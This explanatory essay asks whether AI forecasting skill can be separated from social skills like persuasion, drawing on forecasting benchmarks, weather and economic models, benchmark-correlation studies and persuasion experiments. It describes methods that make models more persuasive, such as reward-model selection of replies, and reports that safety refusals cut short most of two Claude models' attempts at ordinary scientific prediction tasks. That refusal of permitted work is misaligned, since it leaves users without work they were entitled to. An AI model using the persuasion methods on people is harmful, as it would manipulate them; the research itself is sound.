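People who use forecasts often want answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen if they took a particular action. When FRI tested such questions in about late 2025, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. FRI researchers expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

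Conditional questions are also easy to misread. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a forecast by Claude Opus 5 about a possible US law pausing the training of frontier AI. The model put the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion at 62 percent if the law passed and 8 percent if it did not. It gave the law a 1.5 percent chance of passing and reasoned that Congress would probably act only after a severe shock. On its figures, learning that a disaster had happened would raise the chance of a pause from 1.5 to about 11 percent. The forecast was reasonable, but a policymaker who wanted to know the law's effects could easily have taken it to mean that the law would cause disasters.

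FutureSearch's remedy is to instruct the system to imagine advising the person who will decide, and to forecast the outcome separately for each option. The company recommends this only when a specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant background, will decide soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. Based on the system's reasoning, FutureSearch judges that the method works about as well as a great human adviser. The company also instructs the system to include other people's reactions, such as donors following a public grant, which is an explicit request for social modeling.

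Another approach is to ask for many conditional forecasts that vary one factor at a time and combine them. This requires the answers to be consistent with each other, and often they are not. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for probabilities of related events in stock-market data and calculated how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against them. The inconsistencies grew when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details could make them ten times worse.

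Causal forecasts are hard to score in the real world because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have therefore turned to Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, form alliances and fight. They can copy a saved game, change one thing and play both versions forward. Lee and colleagues switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. All nine models they compared forecast the altered game better, on average, when told of the change. In a separate trial, however, telling Claude Opus 4.5 about the switch to a republic worsened its Brier score from 0.169 to 0.360, which is worse than always answering 50 percent. When it was given a dummy condition instead, its score was 0.165. Lee and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations, not a full test.

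*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in a larger experiment, which used 475 Freeciv worlds and 11 kinds of change, from destroying cities to making a civilization more aggressive. A forecast scores 1 if it predicts every effect exactly and 0 if it predicts that the change has no effect. With a full view of the game, nine of eleven models scored below −0.3, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08. Most models predicted the direction of an effect better than chance, but they often exaggerated its size, and they changed their forecasts about as much for trivial edits as for real ones.

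These errors give less protection against manipulation than they might seem to. A campaign choosing among 100 drafts only needs to rank them, and a predictor that tripled every effect would still rank them perfectly. The models' errors are less regular, which makes their rankings worse, but better information can correct some of these errors. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual on the game and a set of tools, its score rose from −0.60 to +0.13. Someone might similarly restore some of the knowledge about persuasion that a developer had withheld from a model by giving it a handbook on the subject.

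The same experiment offers some evidence that a model can forecast well without being good at reading others. GLM-5.3 was the best model at forecasting quantities such as population and treasury, but when it compared pairs of civilizations on hidden traits such as aggression, it was right only half the time, no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 56 percent of the time. The civilizations' behavior revealed little about these traits, since even a statistical model with detailed behavioral records reached only 59 percent. The civilizations were also programs rather than people.

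Li and colleagues had four models advise another model that was playing the game. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 appeared to help the most, although Kimi K3 made better ordinary forecasts. Kimi K3 was worse at inferring hidden traits and rules, and in the cases the researchers examined, good advice often depended on inferring a rival's intentions. Four advisers provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that removing social modeling from a forecaster could make its advice worse even if its forecasting scores stayed the same.

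### Returning only a probability

A developer could leave the model unchanged and restrict its output to a probability. The model then couldn't flatter users, hold a conversation or write an argument tailored to one reader, which are the obvious ways for a language model to manipulate someone. A probability can still influence people, as a forecast of a bank run does, but it offers far fewer ways to manipulate them.

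Many users would find such a system less useful. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* says that most of its clients' leaders need a range of outcomes with reasons. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* says that the companies' offering includes the ability to cross-check a forecast's assumptions. Reasons can also prevent serious mistakes. Without Claude Opus 5's explanation, the policymaker would see only 62 percent and 8 percent, and might conclude that a pause on AI training causes disasters.

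As a compromise, the forecaster could return the probabilities of the main sub-questions and a list of sources, but no prose. For the forecast about respiratory infections, users might see the chance that a treatment passes its trials and the chance that enough people use it. They could then check the assumptions without reading a persuasive essay, though the forecaster could still mislead them by its choice of sub-questions.

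Limiting a forecaster to bare probabilities would not stop the campaign with 100 drafts, which needs only a number for each. Limiting it to an approved list of questions would help more, and so would rounding its answers. Rounding to the nearest 10 percentage points would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008, if the original answers were spread evenly. That is a small fraction of what Turtel and colleagues gained from training. Drafts whose effects differed by only a couple of points would mostly get the same answer. But the campaign could look for drafts that pushed the answer across a rounding boundary, or ask about several levels of support in turn. Rounding also would not hide the large effects that a letter to one powerful person might have, and it would turn a 4 percent risk of catastrophe into zero.

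Restricting a forecasting service's output to a number doesn't change the underlying model, so the component models inside a scaffold may still write persuasive arguments for one another. The restriction also withholds very little if the company rents out its models, because customers could ask an ordinary chatbot running on the same model to write a persuasive letter.

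## Forecasters trained only on physical or scientific data

Some forecasters have no social skills because their developers never trained them on anything that could teach them about people. Weather models are the clearest case. Other narrow forecasters predict economic totals or epidemics from past numbers alone, or predict the results of experiments from scientific papers.

### A weather model

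The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization, has run AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones since 2025. The current version, *AIFS ENS v2*, has been in use since May 12, 2026. Its inputs are physical: temperature, wind and humidity at up to 14 levels of the atmosphere, surface pressure, soil moisture, ocean waves, and background information such as terrain and time of year. The model uses recent snapshots of the whole globe to predict the weather six hours later. It then starts again from its own prediction, and after 60 steps it has a 15-day forecast. Random noise makes each run slightly different. ECMWF produces 51 runs four times a day, so if 17 of them show frost in Madrid next Tuesday, the forecast chance of frost is one in three.

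*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) presents the training method behind the first version. The method uses the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for quantities. This score is the average distance between the runs and the actual value, minus half the average distance between runs (counting each run's zero distance to itself). Lower is better. If the wind is actually 6 meters per second, two runs of 4 and 8 score 2 − 1 = 1, while two runs of 8 score 2 − 0 = 2. Both pairs miss by 2 on average, but the first pair shows the uncertainty. The score equals the Brier score for "the wind will be below x", added up over every possible x, so it rewards honesty for the same reason. The second version uses a different loss, which compares forecasts with the weather at several scales.

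ECMWF found that the first version improved on the physics-based forecasts by up to 25 percent, but did worse high in the atmosphere. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that the AI runs were significantly better at forecasting wind speed near the ground in the tropics and in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, but worse in the far south.

The model still depends on physics. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model, and each forecast starts from the physics-based system's estimate of current conditions. The first version became less accurate when ECMWF started it from an upgraded physics model's data, so the center had to upgrade both systems on the same day. But nothing in this process involves beliefs or motives, and users cannot give the model a message to evaluate.

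### Forecasting numbers that people generate

A time-series foundation model is a neural network that learns from thousands of series of numbers and can then forecast a new one without further training. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes one of the strongest. Given the recent history of a town's electricity use, for example, the model continues the patterns it recognizes, much as a language model continues a sentence. It returns quantiles, such as a level that electricity use has a 90 percent chance of being below. If the user supplies related series, such as electricity use in neighboring towns, the model uses them too, which helps most when each history is short.

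*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) points out that time series foundation models extend only to new series, while language models can take on entirely different tasks. Most time series foundation models take only a single series as input, according to *t0* (2026).

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, first trained a model on about ten million artificial series and no real data. The series included trends with seasonal cycles, sudden steps, spikes and random drift. The model received the first part of each series and predicted the rest. The training penalized an estimate of the 90th percentile nine times as heavily for being too low as for being too high, which pushes the estimate toward the true 90th percentile. The researchers then adapted the model to economics using simulations from standard economic models and reshuffled blocks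 of past data, all based on figures available at the time of each forecast. The finished model has one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, and was not trained on any text.

They tested it on 123 US economic series from 1999 to 2024, against a simple benchmark that predicts each value from the one before. One month ahead, the model's typical error was about 3 percent smaller than the benchmark's, and a year ahead it was less than 1 percent smaller. It did much better on payroll employment, which adds up millions of hiring decisions, with an error 25 percent smaller at one month and 10 percent smaller at a year.

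The federal funds rate is a harder test of the idea that narrow models can't predict decisions, because a committee of the US central bank steers it. One month ahead, the model's error was 14 percent smaller than the benchmark's, and Chronos-2's was 13 percent smaller. One year ahead, both models' errors were about the same as the benchmark's. Understanding the committee probably contributed little to the one-month results. Central banks tend to move rates in a series of small steps in the same direction, and the data are monthly averages, so a rate change in the middle of one month automatically shifts the next month's figure.

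Carriero and colleagues left out January to June 2020 to keep the pandemic from distorting their comparison. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it removes the months when government orders and public fear mattered most. In April 2020 alone, US employers cut about 20 million jobs, which no model could have predicted from earlier payroll figures. Carriero and colleagues also cite work by Guerron-Quintana and colleagues in which Chronos-2's lead over a standard economic model was largest during crises. That suggests Chronos-2 adjusts faster once a crisis shows up in the data, which is useful but not the same as predicting the crisis.

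Epidemics also depend on behavior. *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 forecasting methods on 40 sets of case counts, 21 of them from Covid. Chronos-2 and TimesFM, a similar model from Google, had the lowest typical errors, especially at long range. Older methods did better on mosquito-borne diseases such as dengue, whose outbreaks are irregular, and on chickenpox, where Panja and colleagues think human contact patterns drive the complexity. There was only one chickenpox dataset, so this is weak evidence that behavior explains the newer models' poorer results. The benchmark also scored single best guesses, not probabilities. Because its data are public, the foundation models may have been trained on some of them. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that such overlap can inflate scores.

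In all these cases, the model detects human behavior only through its effects on the numbers. A lockdown announced this morning does not affect the forecast until cases fall. Some newer models, including the one in *t0*, accept extra inputs whose future values the user already knows. A retailer could enter several advertising budgets and compare the predicted sales. This would be a crude tool for influencing people, because it could compare amounts of advertising but not the wording. Its predictions would also reflect past correlations that may not be causal.

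### A language model that read only neuroscience

Language models can also be narrow. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a design OpenAI released in 2019, only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. The papers came to 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

They tested the model on BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts published in 2023. Neuroscientists had written a second version of each abstract that changed the result, for example from "decreases" to "increases", and kept the rest coherent. The version whose text the model predicted better counted as its choice. The model was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 human experts and 50 percent for guessing. With only 200 items, the model's figure could easily be off by 3 or 4 points.

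A GPT-2 model trained first on web text and then on the neuroscience papers scored 63.5 percent, so the web text added almost nothing at this size. Much larger general models scored about 15 points higher. Luo, Sun and Love caution against attributing that gap to size alone, and their experiment can't show how much of it came from broader training data.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained a 774-million-parameter version that beat the experts. A copy trained and tested on the same papers with the characters reversed did just as well. Different abstracts were difficult for the models than for the experts, and the correlation between their judgments was only about 0.09. So predicting a result in this format doesn't require reading the way people do.

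This is the closest anyone has come to a forecaster that reads text but knows little about people, though the evidence has two weaknesses. The training text included some human psychology, because neuroscience papers include studies of behavior and cognition, and neither team tested the models' social skills. The task was also very narrow, since the model only compared two finished abstracts and didn't have to find information or state a probability.

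### General models and scientific experiments

Later work has mostly tested general-purpose models on harder questions. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models from around the end of 2025 answered 14 to 26 percent correctly, and human experts about 20 percent. The experts could tell which of their answers to trust, with accuracy rising from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20 percent of the time regardless of their confidence.

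Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave newer models up to eight hours, web access and scientific software. The models ranked items in 116 tasks, such as ten battery solvents by how well they conduct. Sixteen tasks came from unpublished experiments, so their answers were not online. On the public tasks, which the researchers chose partly for their difficulty, the best system scored 0.478, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0. Giving GPT-6 Astra nearly five times as long brought no detectable gain. The systems' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), which suggests that the systems share mistaken rules of thumb.

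These models have extensive social skills, which have no obvious use in ranking solvents. A developer who removed those skills without harming others should lose little on such questions. A developer who trained a model only on science might lose more, since the strongest general models did best, though neither study tested a science-only model. Restrictions can also block more than intended. Tu and colleagues found that safety refusals cut short most attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, usually when the task involved chemistry, biology or medicine.

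The outcomes of machine-learning experiments depend even less directly on human choice, because a program computes the score. For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had AI models propose changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, then asked five models how much each change would help or hurt. Claude Opus 5.5 did best across 269 proposed changes. It got the direction right 82 percent of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49), but it underestimated large effects.

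One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza had succeeded. One proposed change was to give the program the giver's username, if known. This improves the predictions greatly, because a giver exists only if someone sent the pizza. Opus 5.5 predicted the improvement almost exactly, while Kimi K3 expected the change to make the predictions worse.

An R² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.7, which is the r in the earlier formula for the campaign with 100 drafts. Bansal and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first achieves about 70 percent of the best idea's gain. That may be optimistic for real research, since they asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, which widens the spread of outcomes. Because r is specific to the subject, a forecaster can be powerful for choosing among experiments but not for choosing among messages.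 A forecaster without social skills is not necessarily harmless, since this one would speed up AI development.

### How much human choice a question contains

One way to grade questions is by how much the answer could change if a few people changed their minds. The table runs from the least change to the most.

| Question type | Where human choice enters | Results from narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
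| Weather over the next two weeks | Hardly at all | Better than physics-based forecasts on most measures |
| Laboratory and machine-learning results | In the design of the experiment | Equal to experts on one neuroscience test; otherwise mostly general models |
| Epidemics | Contact, vaccination and public-health orders | Best on average, weaker on some irregular outbreaks |
| Prices and economic totals | Millions of decisions, many of them guesses about other people's | Usually small gains over a simple benchmark |
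| Elections | Millions of votes, and the strategies of a few campaigns | Not tried in these studies |
| Decisions by named leaders | One person or a small group | Only a regular series, the federal funds rate, at short range |

The order is rough, because the time span and the available records matter as well as the subject. For example, weather in 2100 depends on energy policy, and a central bank's next move may be easier to predict from numbers than next year's oil price, even though fewer people decide the bank's move.

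These systems show that an AI can forecast well on some questions without any social skill. The weather model is the strongest example because it has no social skill and beats the main alternative. The economic models show the same for some totals that result from human activity, but their gains are smaller and mostly at short range.

### Answering an ordinary question

None of these systems could take a question in plain English, read the news and reply with a probability. For some questions, a simple program could get the probability from a time-series model. To answer the earlier question of whether US consumer prices would be up at least 4.0 percent over the year, the program would fetch the price series, run the model and find where 4.0 falls among the predicted quantiles. If it falls at the 80th percentile, the answer is 20 percent. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from templates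 and public data, so a system with no language model could attempt many of them. Its score would be easy to obtain and would be a useful measure of how well a system can forecast without any knowledge of people.

The question about suspending tariffs on Indian imports has no such series. The relevant evidence is in news reports and officials' statements, so the system needs a language model, and the neuroscience model is far from able to use that evidence. A developer could train a larger model on general text with the social material filtered out, but like the scaffolds described earlier, it would still need some social modeling to weigh what the officials say.

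## What correlations between benchmarks show

Forecasters that can answer ordinary questions run on language models, and there are now hundreds of these to compare. If forecasting and social skill depend on each other, models that are good at one should be good at the other. Nobody appears to have published a comparison across models of forecasting with either persuasion or theory of mind. But researchers have compared each skill with general benchmarks, and the results suggest that forecasting and social skill would correlate strongly. That correlation alone would be weak evidence that the skills can't be separated, because almost all benchmarks correlate strongly with one another.

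### The general-capability factor

When many benchmarks correlate, a single score, the general-capability factor, can summarize most of the differences between models. To extract it, a researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores don't dominate. The researcher then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns and finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them, the weights are all positive and the sum works as an overall score.

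The stronger the correlations, the more of the variation this one score captures. For K benchmarks that all have the same correlation r with one another, its share is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

Ten unrelated tests would give 10 percent, and ten tests with correlations of 0.7 would give 73 percent.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across about 15 benchmarks. Rank correlation compares the order of the models and ignores the gaps between their scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank on a math test almost as well as another math test would. The correlation for each pair of benchmarks is rough, because Epoch required only five models in common.

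*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a separate analysis by Epoch AI, found that the first component captured about half the variance in scores. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, although the tests ranged from graduate-level science to programming and games. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch estimated the missing scores from those of similar models.

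In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) studied a larger set of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They used factor analysis, a related method that captures only the variation that tests share. One factor explained 75 percent of the variance, which implies a typical correlation of about 0.75 between any two of the benchmarks.

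Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the comparable figure for people taking mental tests at 40 to 60 percent. Language models' abilities probably look more unified than people's partly because early models are bad at everything and recent ones are good at nearly everything.

Correlations also depend on which tests are used. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models written versions of 13 tasks from psychology laboratories, such as remembering lists of words and ignoring distractions. The first component captured only 39 percent of the variance, equivalent to a typical correlation of about 0.34 between tasks, and was strongly correlated with model size. Correlations between standard benchmarks may therefore overstate how unified models' abilities are, since many of those benchmarks test similar academic and technical work.

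### Social tests

*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) tested how well models judge emotions, using 60 questions about tense conversations. In one, Cecilia accuses an art critic, Brandon, of dissecting art like a dead body, and the model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon feels. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. With a correlation this high, it seems very unlikely that a model would know a lot but read people badly.

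The correlation is so high partly because the models differed so much. The scores ran from 2 for Ada, an early OpenAI model, to 63 for GPT-4. If the models tested had differed only a fifth as much in general ability, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would have been about 0.62 instead of 0.97. Today's leading models are much closer to one another than Ada was to GPT-4, so they could differ noticeably in social skill despite the high correlation that EQ-Bench reported.

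Different social tests may not measure the same skill. CogBattery includes two tasks that test reasoning about beliefs. In one, the model predicts where characters will look for an object when they may be wrong about its location. In the other, it works out chains of beliefs, such as what one person thinks another person knows. Hou and colleagues grouped these two tasks as "social reasoning" and sorted the other 11 into four more groups, including working memory. They then predicted each model family's score on one task from its overall performance on the others, and checked whether adding its results on tasks from the same group improved the prediction. Adding those results reduced the error by 3 percent, with an interval from 6 percent worse to 6 percent better. About 15 percent of all possible random groupings did at least as well.

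This is some evidence that the groups don't correspond to distinct abilities in models. When Hou and colleagues simulated data with groups about as distinct as those in one human sample, the real grouping nearly always beat at least 95 percent of random ones. But the test covered all five groups together, so it can't show whether the two mind-reading tasks belong together.

Other studies also find that a model can have one social skill without another. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compared versions of the Llama, Phi and Mistral models and found that they consistently got better at understanding a story, but their progress on questions about the characters' minds varied by series and task. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a model can persuade effectively without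 explicitly reasoning about the other person's mind, for example by using rhetorical strategies. OpenAI's o3 was especially good at this. A forecaster that fails a theory-of-mind test could therefore still be persuasive, so testers would have to measure persuasion directly.

The correlation between general capability and skill at predicting people varies just as much. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 35 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. General capability explained 60 percent of the differences in how well the models reproduced Canadians' answers to an international survey of values, but only 6 percent for Pakistanis' answers. Across 22 psychology experiments, the correlation between general capability and skill at predicting participants' choices ranged from 0.85 to roughly zero. Some of the weakest correlations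 came from experiments on risk-taking, or on groups that differ from the general population, such as people with amnesia.

A generally capable model can therefore be poor at simulating some people. This is only limited reassurance for a developer worried about manipulation, because the groups that models simulate best include some of the largest audiences for AI products.

### Forecasting tests

Forecasting skill also correlates with general capability, though the published correlations are weaker than EQ-Bench's. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the test of the same name, compared models' Brier scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was −0.68, so higher-rated models tended to make more accurate forecasts. The p-value of 0.003 implies a sample of about 17 models.

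This may be the closest published result to a correlation between world forecasting and a social skill, because the Arena rating depends on what people like. But voters also reward correct facts and working code, and a model can write an answer people prefer without changing anyone's mind.

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, while fundraising was still under way. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.74 with the final totals. The best of three human investors reached 0.45.

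Csaszar and colleagues then asked which general benchmarks predicted success in the tournament. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accounted for 32 percent of the variation in success among 19 models. Scores on a programming test accounted for 9 percent, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, for 4 percent. The researchers suggest that foresight depends more on deep reasoning than on knowing facts.

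Nineteen models are too few to support that conclusion. An R² of 0.32 is a correlation of 0.57, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.15 to 0.81. The figure for MMLU-Pro is 0.20, well within that range. The tournament scores are also noisy. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 new projects, the models' rankings in the two rounds correlated at only 0.54. They describe the benchmark comparison as exploratory.

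The Kickstarter task also involves a good deal of social modeling. A project's total depends on how thousands of people respond to a pitch, so a model that ranks projects well may have some of the skill needed to rank a campaign's drafts. The skills overlap only partly, because the projects differed in what they were selling as well as in how they described it. Still, removing social skills would probably hurt performance on this forecasting task.

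Ziems and colleagues included a forecasting task about individuals. Models received a person's answers to an American survey over several decades, on subjects such as how often they talked on the phone with friends, and predicted that person's 2019 answer. They report that general capability explained 60 percent of the differences in accuracy between models (r² = 0.60). Yet accuracy had almost no correlation with a test of multi-step reasoning (0.04) or a test of programming (0.10). Among individual benchmarks, it correlated most with TruthfulQA (0.43), which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

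These figures are hard to reconcile. The measure of general capability was the first principal component of the benchmarks, which captured 62 percent of their variance. If none of those benchmarks correlates above 0.43 with the forecasts, the component's correlation with the forecasts can be at most 0.43 / √0.62, or about 0.55, which gives an r² of 0.30. So unless the calculations used different sets of models, the link with general capability is at most half as strong as reported.

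A correlation based on one forecasting benchmark might not hold for another, because forecasting involves more than one skill. For example, more capable models did worse on the long-range growth forecasts that Merrill and colleagues tested.

### Controlling for general capability

Most language models have similar designs, and their developers train them on much of the same text. Newer models tend to use more computing power. Any two skills that improve over time will therefore correlate, even if developers improve them in unrelated ways. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variance in scores on five benchmarks. If release date accounted for 60 percent of the variance in both forecasting and social skill, the two would have a correlation of 0.60 even if they had nothing else in common.

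Release date explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks. Among the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first component captured 90 percent of the variance, and it still captured 77 percent after Krakauer removed the trend over time. Some models are better than others of the same age at almost everything, perhaps because their developers spent more on training.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two skills are related among models with the same general capability. Suppose that, across many models, forecasting and social skill have a correlation of 0.80. Forecasting has a correlation of 0.90 with general capability, and social skill has one of 0.85. (These numbers are invented.) General capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 between the two skills, leaving only 0.035 to explain. The partial correlation rescales this remainder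 by the variation that general capability does not account for:

(0.80 − 0.765) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.85²)) = 0.035 / 0.23 ≈ 0.15.

The partial correlation of 0.15 is much weaker than the raw correlation of 0.80, but it is sensitive to small changes in the raw figure. A raw correlation of 0.84 would give a partial correlation of 0.33, and 0.76 would give −0.02. With 30 models, the 95 percent interval around 0.15 would run from about −0.23 to 0.49. Narrowing it to 0.1 either way would take nearly 400 models, and more in practice, because models from the same developer are not independent.

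Errors in the measure of general capability also affect the partial correlation. If a tenth of the variance in that measure were noise, and the other two measures were perfect, the true partial correlation would be −0.36. The same published numbers could therefore imply a slight positive link or a moderate negative one, depending on how much error a researcher assumes in each measure.

The measure of general capability should also come from tests other than those under study. Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks, found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialization. But the component is nearly an average of the same five scores. Subtracting it makes the remainders sum to roughly zero, so their correlations would average about −0.25 however specialized the models were.

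A low or zero partial correlation would mean only that forecasting and social skill have little or no link beyond general capability. Good forecasters could still usually have strong social skill. In the invented example, a model two standard deviations above average at forecasting has an expected social skill 1.6 standard deviations above average. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the chance that its social skill is no better than average is about 1 in 250. If general capability brings social skill, a developer who keeps general capability for the sake of forecasting will also keep much of the social skill.

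A high correlation between forecasting and social skills among existing models would not prove that the two can't be separated. Developers of general-purpose models want them to be good at everything, so the data include few models built to have some skills and lack others. ECMWF's weather model forecasts well without any social skill, but it can't take language benchmarks, so it would not appear in the data.

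Researchers could fill in the real numbers fairly cheaply. Epoch AI now publishes ForecastBench scores alongside its other benchmarks, so the main gap is a set of persuasion and theory-of-mind scores for the same models. It would be best to use forecasts made without market prices, because copying a price takes no forecasting skill, and models released within a few months of each other. The exceptions might be more useful than the average. A single language model that forecasts unusually well for its general capability but persuades unusually badly would be worth studying closely, whatever the correlation. (Experiments on human audiences do find differences in persuasiveness between frontier models.)

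### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch offers two explanations for the general-capability factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers do the work needed to build them.

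Benchmark scores would look nearly the same whether the correlation between forecasting and social skill is contingent or deep. If it is contingent, a developer could improve forecasting and withhold social skills by not doing the work that makes a model good with people. If it is deep, training a model to forecast better would also make it better at reading people, and removing that skill would probably damage its forecasting.

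Epoch found a modest sign in its own data that correlations between skills depend partly on what developers train for. After the general factor, the next component separated models that were good at working as agents on computers but weaker at vision and math from those with the opposite profile. The models that were better as agents were mostly Anthropic's Claude models, hence "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced math. Epoch considers this weak evidence because the component was only borderline significant. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialized training data, which they would have less reason to buy if all skills improved together.

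Ziems and colleagues provide evidence on both sides. They also tested 85 smaller models that had the same design, were trained on the same web text, and differed mainly in size and the computing power used to train them. More computing power reliably improved predictions of people's opinions, choices and later lives, though nobody had trained the models for these tasks. This fits the deep explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that web text contains a lot about people and larger models learn more from it.

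Their survey results favor the simpler account. General capability tracked skill at simulating a country's people more closely for countries whose big cities were mentioned more often in a sample of web text (rank correlation 0.8). If a single deep ability were enough, the amount of text about a place should matter less. The comparison covered only 17 countries and regions, and city names are a crude measure of what a model has read about a population. But it suggests that social skill depends at least partly on social material in the training data. To benefit from a contingent world, a developer would have to change that data, because models learn about people from ordinary web text even if no one intends it.

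Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark that measures something developers have not trained for. If scores on it still correlate with general capability, that supports the deep explanation. But outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data, so they cannot be sure that a benchmark meets this condition. Persuasion would be a poor choice because the web is full of advertising and argument.

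Training a model in one skill and measuring the effect on others would be more informative than comparing different models. Researchers could train a model only on forecasting questions about rainfall and commodity prices. If it also became better at theory of mind, that would favor the deep explanation, while better forecasting with unchanged social scores would favor the contingent one. The model would have the same design and original data before and after this training, so the experiment would avoid most of the problems that make comparisons between models hard to interpret.

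## Experiments on what makes AI persuasive

To build a forecaster that is bad at persuasion, a developer has to know what makes a language model good at it. Researchers study this by having people talk with models and measuring how the people's opinions change. Much of a model's persuasiveness seems to come from its command of facts, which a forecaster also needs, but some comes from training that a forecaster could do without.

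### Size, training, prompts and personalization

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

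Talking with GPT-4.5 shifted people's opinions by about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 points for reading a 200-word message it had written. So a forecaster that could attach a short explanation, but not discuss it, might be about a third less persuasive. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the change in opinion remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. Persuasion training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent and prompting by up to 27 percent. Model size and personalization had smaller effects.

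| Change | Average extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the person | 0.4 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (within the margin of error) |
| Choosing an open model's replies with a reward model | 2.3 |
| Choosing a frontier model's replies with a reward model | 0.6 |
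| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference in persuasiveness probably comes from OpenAI's training after the initial stage. OpenAI does not publish the details, so outsiders can't tell whether that training aimed at anything like persuasion. The difference was slightly larger than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

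### Forecasting which reply will persuade

The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training. In one, they trained open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this made no detectable difference. The other used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies.

To build the reward model, the researchers collected 56,283 more conversations between people and GPT-4o, along with the people's opinions. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's belief would change at each turn. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

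The reward model therefore forecasts what someone will believe if they read a given reply, and the person's later answers show how accurate the forecast was. Choosing the best of 12 replies is the same procedure as the campaign's choice among 100 drafts.

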